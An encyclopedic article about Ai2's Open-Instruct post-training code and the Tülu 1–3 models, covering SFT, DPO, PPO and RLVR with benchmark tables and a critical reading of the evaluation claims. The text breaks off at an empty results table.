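# Open-Instruct: Ai2's open post-training code and the Tülu models

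## What Open-Instruct is, and the first Tülu models, 2023 to mid-2024

Open-Instruct is a public code repository for post-training language models, which means turning a model that can only continue text into an assistant that answers requests. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, runs it and released the first version on 9 June 2023, together with a family of models named Tülu after a hybrid camel.

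According to Ai2's documentation, *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the repository holds code for supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Ai2 also publishes the trained models and much of the data. It no longer maintains the repository's own evaluation scripts and points users to a separate tool, OLMES. The code has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It is still in development, and Ai2's *Releases* lists version 0.2.0 in March 2026.

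Three papers cover the first year: Tülu 1 (June 2023), Tülu 2 (November 2023) and Tülu 2.5 (mid-2024). All three use the same few training methods.

### The training methods

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues that training on example conversations. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the Tülu 1 paper, converted all their data to one chat format, with a marker before each turn and another at the end of each answer, so that the model learns when to stop. They then trained on the loss

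$$L = -\sum_j m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}),$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if token $t_j$ belongs to an answer by the assistant and 0 otherwise. This is the masked loss. The model reads the user's words as context but gets no training signal for predicting them, and in a long conversation every one of the assistant's answers counts.

SFT only shows the model answers to imitate. Preference data adds a comparison: a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The verdict can come from a person, from another language model, or from something like the votes on a web forum. One way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a language model whose output layer returns a single number $R_\psi(x,y)$ instead of a next token. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the Tülu 2.5 paper, give its usual loss:

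$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y_c) - R_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is preferred over the other. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

The assistant (the "policy", $\pi_\theta$) then trains to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model it started as:

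$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_\psi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A reward model's scores are an imperfect measure of quality, so without the penalty the policy will end up producing odd text that scores well.

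Proximal policy optimization (PPO) pursues this objective by trial and error. The policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it. Each token's reward includes its share of the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score for the whole answer. A second trained network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The token's "advantage" is the actual return minus that estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it clips the size of each update. The method is slow. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, generating the answers took more than 95% of the training time.

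Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the reward model and the sampling. The KL-penalised objective has a known best solution, in which the policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Put this into the reward-model loss and $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $d_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when the policy gives answer $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does. Then the loss is

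$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_\theta(y_c) - d_\theta(y_r))\big)\Big].$$

DPO training widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to the reference model. This is simpler than PPO, but DPO trains only on answers collected beforehand, while PPO trains on answers the policy generates during training.

### Tülu 1: which instruction data works

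In early 2023 several groups advertised open chatbots as nearly equal to ChatGPT, mostly based on a few tests judged by a language model. Wang and colleagues checked this claim on a wider set of tests. They collected 12 public instruction datasets, which contained academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, answers that people wrote from scratch, outputs of OpenAI's models, and conversations that chatbot users had shared (ShareGPT). They fine-tuned models from 6.7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly Meta's LLaMA, and compared the datasets one by one on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

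No dataset gave the best results on every test, and the trade-offs were large. Training on CoT, a set of worked reasoning examples, raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems (GSM8k) from 14.5% to 40.0%, partly because CoT includes GSM8k's own training questions. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 open-ended requests with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model trained on CoT won 6.0% of these comparisons, while the one trained on ShareGPT won 70.5%. But training on ShareGPT lowered the score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in 11 languages, from 43.2 to 30.5. The largest drop came from training on SuperNI, a collection of academic tasks with very short answers, which lowered the score on the reasoning test Big-Bench Hard from 39.3 to 4.5.

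A mixture of seven datasets had the best average, 45.2 against 42.0 for ShareGPT alone, although it came first on only two of the six tests. The Tülu models are LLaMA models trained on this mixture. The base model mattered about as much as the data. Four base models of around 7 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture, averaged between 22.2 (OPT, pretrained on 180 billion tokens) and 45.7 (Llama 2, on 2 trillion). That spread is nearly as wide as the one between the worst and the best instruction data. Fine-tuning also helped stronger models less. At 65 billion parameters, Tülu scored half a point higher than plain LLaMA on the knowledge test MMLU and almost four points lower on Big-Bench Hard.

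Wang and colleagues report that the best model in each evaluation reached, on average, 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's. These figures combine results from different models, and no single model reached them. Tülu 65B averaged 56.7, which is 78% of ChatGPT's 72.3 and 65% of GPT-4's 86.9.

A finding about GPT-4 as a judge proved more useful for later work. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the AlpacaEval win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 merely counts words. The correlation cannot settle the question, because the datasets with long answers were often also the ones that stronger models had written. However, GPT-4 favoured the 7-billion-parameter Tülu over a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4% of comparisons won), while 18 human raters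 found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. The raters and GPT-4 agreed on most other comparisons.

### Tülu 2: preference training at 70 billion parameters

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) moved to Llama 2 and rebuilt the training data. The new mixture has 326,154 examples, down from 490,445. About a third are from ShareGPT (114,046 examples). FLAN, a collection of academic tasks, and CoT supply 50,000 each, and two newer sets of GPT-generated instructions, WizardLM and Open-Orca, supply 30,000 each. The rest come from smaller sets, including 7,544 tasks on scientific papers and 140 handwritten examples that teach the model its own name and maker. Ivison and colleagues also raised the maximum length of a training example from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, which cut the number of truncated examples from 63,900 to 20.

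The average gain from better data shrank as models grew, from 13% at 7 billion parameters to 1% at 70 billion. Scores on GSM8k and TydiQA fell at every size.

The larger novelty was DPO. Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of roughly 60,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 had rated, and borrowed their settings from Zephyr, a 7-billion model. The same settings worked at 70 billion, in a run that took about seven days. To their knowledge this was the largest DPO-trained model anyone had released. They sum up the result as better open-ended answers "without degrading model capabilities". Their own scores allow a check:

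| Test | Tülu 2 70B | with DPO | Change at 70B | Change at 13B | Change at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.3 | 67.8 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| GSM8k (maths) | 73.0 | 71.5 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 68.4 | 66.0 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| TydiQA (11 languages) | 53.6 | 35.8 | −17.8 | −13.5 | −1.9 |
| Codex-Eval (coding) | 68.5 | 68.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +3.1 |
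| AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | 86.6 | 95.1 | +8.5 | +10.6 | +11.2 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −6.5 |
| Average | 73.8 | 72.1 | −1.7 | +0.1 | +1.6 |

The claim is false as a general statement. The 70-billion-parameter model lost a third of its TydiQA score, which lowered its overall average, and Ivison and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that multilingual ability dropped significantly. SFT had already reduced the TydiQA score from the 62.6 of plain Llama 2 70B. For the English tests the claim is roughly right. The changes in knowledge and coding at 70 billion are tiny, and the loss in maths may amount to three questions, if the 200-question sample from Tülu 1 was still in use. Big-Bench Hard supports the claim less well, with drops of two to three points at two of the three sizes. Excluding TydiQA, the 70-billion average rose from 77.2 to 78.2,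 but only because of AlpacaEval. Excluding both tests, it fell slightly, from 75.3 to 74.8.

The reason for the drop in TydiQA scores is less clear. Ivison and colleagues point to the training data, which is overwhelmingly English at both stages, so answers in other languages become unusual output for the model. Longer answers may also have lowered the scores. TydiQA measures the overlap between the model's answer and a short reference, so a wordier model loses points even when its facts are right, and DPO did make the models wordier. The published scores cannot separate this change in style from a loss of knowledge.

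Longer answers may also account for part of the AlpacaEval gain. The 70-billion model's answers on that test grew about 40% longer, and AlpacaEval scores had closely tracked length a few months earlier. GPT-4, which grades AlpacaEval, had also rated the training pairs, so the model was trained on its grader's preferences. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also grades, the 70-billion model improved from 7.49 to 7.89 out of 10, but the 7-billion model did not improve, despite gaining 11 points on AlpacaEval.

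### Tülu 2.5: separating the ingredients

By 2024 many groups were using preference training, but their data, algorithms and tests differed, so it was hard to tell which choices mattered. Ivison and colleagues started with the supervised fine-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, which averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks grouped by skill, and varied one factor at a time.

Preference data had the largest effect. The researchers ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. UltraFeedback gave the highest average, raising instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8 and truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3. This version of UltraFeedback left out the prompts from the truthfulness test, which had contaminated the Tülu 2 runs. Factual knowledge scores hardly changed with any dataset. The lowest averages came from training on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public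 site for comparing chatbots, and the 2024 batch of votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Dataset size mattered little, as HelpSteer, with 9,270 examples, did as well as HH-RLHF, with 158,530.

In both of the best-value datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, annotators rated each answer separately on several aspects, such as helpfulness, and the scores were then averaged. Using these averages instead of UltraFeedback's single overall score raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0. The quality of the answers seemed to matter less. When Ivison and colleagues built three subsets of UltraFeedback from the answers of strong, middling and weak models, the results were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

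The choice of algorithm had the second-largest effect. PPO beat DPO on each of five datasets when both used the same labelled data, by 0.7 points on average and 1.2 at most. Differences in individual skills were larger. PPO gained 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and lost 2.5 in truthfulness, but some of the gains depend on a single dataset. The safety gain comes from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO reduced safety less than DPO did (79.4 against 67.3). On the other four datasets, PPO was very slightly less safe on average.

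A better reward model should make PPO better still. Ivison and colleagues tried a larger one (70 billion parameters instead of 13) and a broader training set, a mix of about 260,000 pairs. They first tested each reward model directly. RewardBench checks whether it ranks known pairs correctly, and in best-of-16 it picks the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. Then they used it in PPO:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8k after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
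|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with by far the best RewardBench score produced the worst assistant of the four. The only overall improvement was 0.6 points, mostly in maths, and came from the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback. In this experiment, a reward model's score on the test was a poor guide to its usefulness in training.

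The last ingredient was the set of prompts that the policy trains on during PPO. These prompts need no labels, so researchers can choose them to target a skill. Training on GSM8k's training questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised GSM8k accuracy from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. Targeted prompts did not help a general assistant. Adding maths and coding prompts to UltraFeedback's lowered the best average from 62.8 to 62.4, and with Llama 3 8B as the base model, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

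The smaller effects are less certain. An appendix on training speed gives an average score of 61.7 for what it describes as the same PPO setup that scores 62.2 in the main results. If these are two runs of one recipe, chance can move the average by half a point, and the 0.6-point gain from the larger reward model could be luck. The evidence for PPO's advantage over DPO is stronger, since PPO scored higher on all five datasets and the difference passes a significance test, but the advantage is small for the extra training time. On 256 TPU chips (Google's AI processors), DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model.

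Ivison and colleagues also extended one PPO run from one pass over the prompts to three. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a version of the benchmark that corrects for length, kept rising. The GSM8k score peaked after one pass, and the score on IFEval, which checks by program whether an answer obeys instructions such as a minimum length, peaked after half a pass, so anyone relying only on the GPT-4 judge would have trained too long. Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks for Tülu 2.5 do not include TydiQA or any other multilingual test, so the study does not show whether PPO would have preserved the ability that DPO had damaged.

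### Which code trained these models

All three projects carry the Open-Instruct name, but most of their models were trained with other code. For Tülu 1, however, Wang and colleagues trained the models on AMD graphics processors with the DeepSpeed library and published that code as the first version of Open-Instruct.

Ivison and colleagues state in the Tülu 2 paper's appendix that they trained the models on TPUs with a modified copy of EasyLM, a separate framework written in Google's JAX, although the introduction cites Open-Instruct for the fine-tuning code. They trained with Open-Instruct, on Nvidia processors, only in their experiments with QLoRA, a less resource-intensive method that updates a small number of added parameters. Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2 DPO 70B* confirms that the DPO training used an EasyLM-based trainer. The Tülu 2.5 paper likewise cites EasyLM for training, and it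 cites Open-Instruct for evaluation. The model cards could still mislead a reader, since some, such as Ai2's *tulu-v2.5-dpo-13b-uf-mean*, list Open-Instruct as the model's repository and name the EasyLM trainer only further down.

At the time, Open-Instruct offered a DPO script for replicating the results. According to the repository's instructions (Ai2, 2023), the script needed at least eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter model, and nobody had tested it across several machines. Ai2 had therefore not tried the public script on anything as large as the 70-billion-parameter run that made the paper well known.

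With the July 2024 update, Ai2's *open instruct* (2023) advised users replicating the SFT stage to switch the loss from a mean to a sum over tokens, to come closer to the large batches of the original training. It also warned that the data script would not rebuild the Tülu 2 mixture exactly, because of randomness and changes to some sources, though the exact data can be downloaded. For DPO, the Tülu 2 appendix gives $\beta = 0.1$, but the Tülu 2.5 appendix gives 0.01 and says that this follows Tülu 2.

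The models are still open. Ai2 also published the EasyLM copy, and its *tulu v25 suite* includes the reward models, value models, preference data and prompts. But someone who ran Open-Instruct in 2023 or early 2024 was running a reimplementation of the Tülu 2 recipe. Ai2 lists Tülu 3, from late 2024, among the models trained with Open-Instruct itself. By then the preference training had also changed. The current script, described in Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, defaults to a version of the loss that corrects for the length of the answers.

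## Tülu 3's data, fine-tuning and evaluation, late 2024

By autumn 2024, open post-training had fallen behind what companies did in private. Lead author Nathan Lambert wrote in his Interconnects launch post, *Tülu 3*, that UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind Tülu 2, was arguably still the best open one a year later. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 3.1 base models and of the finished "Instruct" assistants, but not the data used to turn one into the other. Ai2 therefore aimed to start from the same base models, beat Meta's assistants, and publish everything. The paper *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting models, which Ai2 released in November 2024 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. A 405-billion-parameter model followed.

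The recipe has four steps: gathering prompts, SFT, preference training, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

### Building the fine-tuning data

Ai2 began with a list of skills: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety. Each skill had its own benchmarks, so the researchers could see where the older Tülu 2 mixture fell short. Llama 3.1 8B trained on that mixture averaged 48.3 across the benchmarks.

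Public datasets supplied many of the prompts. WildChat contains real conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT, people wrote the prompts in No Robots and OpenAssistant by hand, and Aya covers dozens of languages. Where public data was scarce, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write new prompts. A language model repeats itself if it gets the same request 100,000 times, so they added a different persona to each request. Each persona was a one-line description of an imaginary person, taken from a collection of about 250,000. A request for a maths problem that would suit a beekeeper gives a different problem from one that would suit a tax accountant. For instruction following, each request also included an example of a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit, taken from the 25 types in IFEval.

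The researchers kept existing answers if a person or a strong model had written them, and generated most of the others with GPT-4o. For the new Python problems they used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also removed empty answers and answers in which a model named itself or its developer. The final mixture has 939,344 examples, nearly three times as many as Tülu 2's:

| Skill | Examples | Share | Main sources |
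|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% | Persona problems (219,940), NuminaMath-TIR, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% | Evol CodeAlpaca, persona Python problems |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant |
| Safety and refusal | 110,983 | 12% | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11% | FLAN, SciRIFF (scientific papers), TableGPT |
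| Many languages | 100,000 | 11% | Aya |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% | Persona prompts with checkable constraints |

The safety data teaches a model when to refuse and when not to. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, with 50,000 examples each, contain plain harmful requests and "jailbreaks", which wrap a harmful request in a story or role-play to get past a model's training. They also contain harmless requests that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers. CoCoNot adds 10,983 examples, many of them harmless requests that a model cannot properly fulfil, such as questions that rest on a false assumption or ask about the model's personal life. Lambert and colleagues found that such contrasting examples helped prevent their models from refusing safe requests.

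To see what each part contributed, they left parts out and trained the 8-billion model again:

| Training data | Average | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
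| Without persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Most parts of the training data improved the skill they targeted and had little effect on others. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points and any other test score by at most about two, which supports the researchers' view that safety data is largely independent of the rest.

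The persona data looks less impressive because it makes up 30% of the mixture, but nearly all of its benefit is a 19-point gain on IFEval. That gain presumably comes from the 29,980 examples built on IFEval's own constraint types. Removing all the persona data, which included about 220,000 maths problems, lowered the model's MATH score by 1.4 points and slightly raised its GSM8K score. The public maths data seems to have been nearly enough for these two tests.

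Lambert and colleagues also found a fault in how their code added up the loss. When a batch is too large for memory, the software splits it into pieces and combines the results. Suppose one piece has $n_1$ answer tokens with total loss $\ell_1$, and another has $n_2$ tokens with total loss $\ell_2$. The correct mean over all tokens and the value that common software computed are

$$\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{n_1+n_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1}+\frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right).$$

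If one piece has 10 answer tokens and the other 1,000, the second formula gives each token in the short piece 100 times the weight of a token in the long one. This largely explained why models trained with Open-Instruct had scored below models trained on TPUs. The researchers switched to summing the loss, which removes the denominators, and retuned the learning rate. Scores also varied noticeably with the random seed, so they trained several times. They tried averaging the resulting weights but kept the best single run at each size.

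### Preference data and length-normalised DPO

Preference data had mattered most in the Tülu 2.5 experiments. For Tülu 3, the researchers built this data by extending UltraFeedback's method to many more prompts. They collected answers to each prompt from several models in a pool. For part of the data, they included answers from the Tülu 3 SFT model so that the comparisons would cover text it produces. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers used the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with a lower mean.

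The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302. Ai2's *tulu 3 datasets* lists the two mixtures separately. The larger mixture adds 82,783 WildChat prompts that the SFT stage had not used and leaves out 19,890 persona prompts with constraints.

Several experiments shaped these mixtures:

- More distinct prompts improved the results, but more pairs for the same prompts did not.
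- Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, and a combination worked best.
- Adding on-policy answers to those of other models beat using other models' answers alone.
- Persona prompts with constraints helped in preference training, while persona maths and coding prompts did not improve the skills they targeted.
- The choice of judge hardly mattered. GPT-4o, cheaper OpenAI models and Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B all led to averages within about a point of each other.

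Tülu 3's data is free to download, but much of it consists of GPT-4o's answers and verdicts, and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models. For the judging, at least, an open model would have worked as well as GPT-4o, so anyone repeating the work could use one instead.

The researchers also changed the DPO loss. In the standard version, an answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model, $d_\theta(y)$, is a sum over its tokens, so it grows with length. If every token's log-probability rises by 0.01, a 100-token answer reaches $d_\theta = 1$ and a 500-token answer reaches 5. A chosen answer that is simply longer can therefore open a gap without any token in it having gained more than the tokens in the rejected answer. Length-normalised DPO divides each sum by the number of tokens in the answer, $|y|$:

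$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{d_\theta(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{d_\theta(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right)\right)\right].$$

In the example, both answers now average 0.01 per token, so the gap between them is zero. The model has to raise the chosen answer's probability per token. These averages are small, so $\beta$ must be much larger than usual. Lambert and colleagues set it to 5, which gives each token the same weight as $\beta = 0.01$ in the standard loss when the answer is 500 tokens long.

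The researchers chose length-normalised DPO after a comparison on UltraFeedback, starting from an earlier SFT model that averaged 55.7. The best length-normalised run reached 57.3. PPO (55.5) and standard DPO (55.2) scored slightly below the starting model, and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, fell to 52.9. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tried more settings for the length-normalised loss than for the standard one. Its scores varied widely with those settings, so a longer search might have helped standard DPO too. PPO also needed more compute, taking about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one.

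Lambert and colleagues also tried two methods that they left out of the recipe. In online DPO, the model generates new answers during training, and a reward model sorts them into chosen and rejected. They hoped this would improve maths, but GSM8K scores barely changed and MATH scores got worse. In rejection sampling, which Meta had used for Llama 3.1, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best one, and the model trains on it. The gains were too small to justify the computing time. Open models often failed to pick the best answer, and the method worked much better when the original answer from the dataset was also a candidate.

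### Development tests, unseen tests and decontamination

A team that checks the same benchmarks after every experiment will gradually fit its recipe to them, even if no test question ever enters the training data. Lambert and colleagues therefore split their tests in two. They used the development set to make decisions, and looked at the unseen set only after the recipe was final. The unseen tests cover similar skills with different questions:

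| Skill | Development tests | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA, Big-Bench Hard, DROP | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, AGIEval |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Six benchmarks | None |

The team wrote IFEval-OOD and HREF. IFEval-OOD works like IFEval but has 52 new constraints. HREF has a judge compare a model's answers with another model's, using human-written answers as a guide.

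All of these tests run in OLMES, Ai2's open evaluation tool, which fixes the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples, and the way the software finds the final answer in the model's text. These choices can change a score by many points. For example, if the software accepts only a bare number and the model writes a sentence, the software marks a correct answer wrong.

A fair test also requires that the training data does not contain the test questions. The researchers tried searching for exact copies, which misses small edits, and for texts with similar meaning, which cannot distinguish a paraphrase from a different problem of the same type. They settled on searching for shared runs of eight tokens. A token in a test question counts as matched if it belongs to an eight-token run that also occurs in a given training prompt. If more than half of the question's tokens match the same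 prompt, the question and prompt count as overlapping.

An invented test question might read: "A baker sells 12 loaves every morning and twice as many every afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in five days?" It has 22 tokens if each word counts as one. If a training prompt changes only the 12 to 15, the 18 tokens from the first "loaves" onwards still match, because they all fall within eight-token runs that the two texts share. That is 82%, so the prompt counts as overlapping. If the prompt also changes "twice" to "half", 13 tokens match (59%) and it still overlaps. If "five" becomes "seven" as well, only the 11 tokens from "as" to "in" match. That is exactly half, so the prompt does not count as overlapping, although it is plainly the same problem with new numbers.

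Lambert and colleagues treated a dataset as contaminated only if it overlapped with more than 2% of a benchmark's questions, which means at least 27 of GSM8K's 1,319. They dropped the whole dataset if the benchmark was in the unseen set. For benchmarks in the development set, they dropped the dataset if they could do without it and otherwise removed only the overlapping prompts.

The check found contamination in several widely used datasets. Evol CodeAlpaca overlapped with about 70% of HumanEval's coding problems, and NuminaMath-TIR with about 18% of MATH. Tülu 3 uses cleaned versions of both. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, overlapped with nearly half of AlpacaEval, perhaps because users had pasted benchmark questions into the chat. Any model trained on the original version of one of these datasets will have inflated scores on the corresponding benchmark.

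### Results after SFT and DPO

The table gives ten of the development scores for both Tülu 3 sizes and for the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Test | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 8B DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tülu 3 70B SFT | Tülu 3 70B DPO | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
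| PopQA (rare facts) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 20.2 | 18.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.4 | 30.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.1 | 63.1 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.3 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 54.4 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 34.2 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 69.9 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 56.4 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 89.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 86.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
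| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 74.7 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 33.4 | 47.7 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 76.5 | 87.0 |

On the full development set, DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from about 60 to about 64.5, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from about 73 to about 76. Both then scored roughly two points above Meta's assistants, so Ai2 had met its goal before the reinforcement learning stage. The smaller Qwen model beat the smaller Tülu with an average of 66.5, mostly because of its lead in maths.

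Tülu's lead over Llama depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2 and safety. On the other eight tests in the table, Llama 3.1 70B averages 75.9 and the DPO-trained Tülu 75.3. At the smaller size, Tülu still leads by 63.5 to 62.6, but only because of PopQA. AlpacaEval 2 has the same weakness as in the Tülu 2 results, because a GPT-4 model grades it and GPT-4o chose the winners in the preference data.

Tülu 3 scores 12 points higher than Llama on safety at both sizes. The score averages six benchmarks, most of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests and jailbreaks. XSTest and WildJailbreakTest also contain harmless requests that a model should answer, so a model that refused everything would not get full marks. However, WildJailbreakTest and WildGuardTest come from the same projects as 100,000 of the SFT examples. Decontamination removes copied questions, but Tülu still trained on attacks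 in a similar style, and no unseen safety test measures how much this helped. Preference training lowered both models' safety scores by more than five points. The SFT experiments suggest a similar tradeoff, since leaving out the WildChat conversations made the model safer but lowered its AlpacaEval score.

On the unseen tests, the DPO models again did better on average than the SFT models, so the team's choices were not just fitted to the development set. Instruction following was the exception, with every model scoring less than half as much on IFEval-OOD as on IFEval, although the two tests have the same form. Tülu 3 had been trained on the constraint types in IFEval, and Lambert and colleagues conclude that a model can overfit to those constraints without learning to follow precise instructions in general. Llama shows the same drop, so the problem is not limited to Ai2's recipe.

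The comparison with Qwen is the least reliable. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 34.2 on DROP, 20 points below the 7-billion version, which looks more like the evaluation failing to read its answers than the model failing to understand the text. If it had matched Llama's DROP score, its average would have risen by 3.6 points from about 72, nearly level with Tülu's. The final table of unseen results omits Qwen, so it does not show which model is better. Ai2 kept the unseen tests out of Tülu 3's development, but outsiders do not know which benchmarks Meta used while developing Llama 3.1. Neither the development tests nor the unseen tests include a multilingual one, so the published scores do not show whether the 100,000 Aya examples in Tülu 3's mixture prevented a loss like Tülu 2's on TydiQA.

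## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the software that runs it, 2024 to 2026

Tülu 3 already outperformed Meta's assistants before the last step of its training, which was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert and colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### A program in place of the reward model

RLVR keeps the objective of the earlier PPO training, including the KL penalty, but a fixed reward for a correct answer replaces the reward model's score:

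$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the program accepts } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A reward model can give a high score to a wrong answer that reads well. A program that compares only the final number with the known solution avoids this, but it doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess also gets the full reward of 10.

Lambert and colleagues trained on about 30,000 prompts of three kinds:

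- **Grade-school maths:** the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K. The program extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the solution.
- **Competition maths:** the 7,500 training questions of MATH, where the program must also cope with different ways of writing the same result.
- **Checkable instructions:** roughly 15,000 requests, each with a constraint of a type found in IFEval. Each constraint type has its own checking function.

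RLVR had precedents. In STaR (2022), a model writes solutions, and developers fine-tune it on those that reach the right answer. Other researchers had rewarded models for code that runs correctly, or applied PPO with right-or-wrong rewards to maths alone. Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of such methods. They extended the approach by using it on several skills at once in a general assistant.

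Training started from the DPO model. PPO worked best when its value model started as a copy of a general reward model. Adding that reward model's scores to the verifiable reward only made the results noisier, so the final recipe leaves them out.

| Test | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B DPO | 70B final | 405B DPO | 405B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
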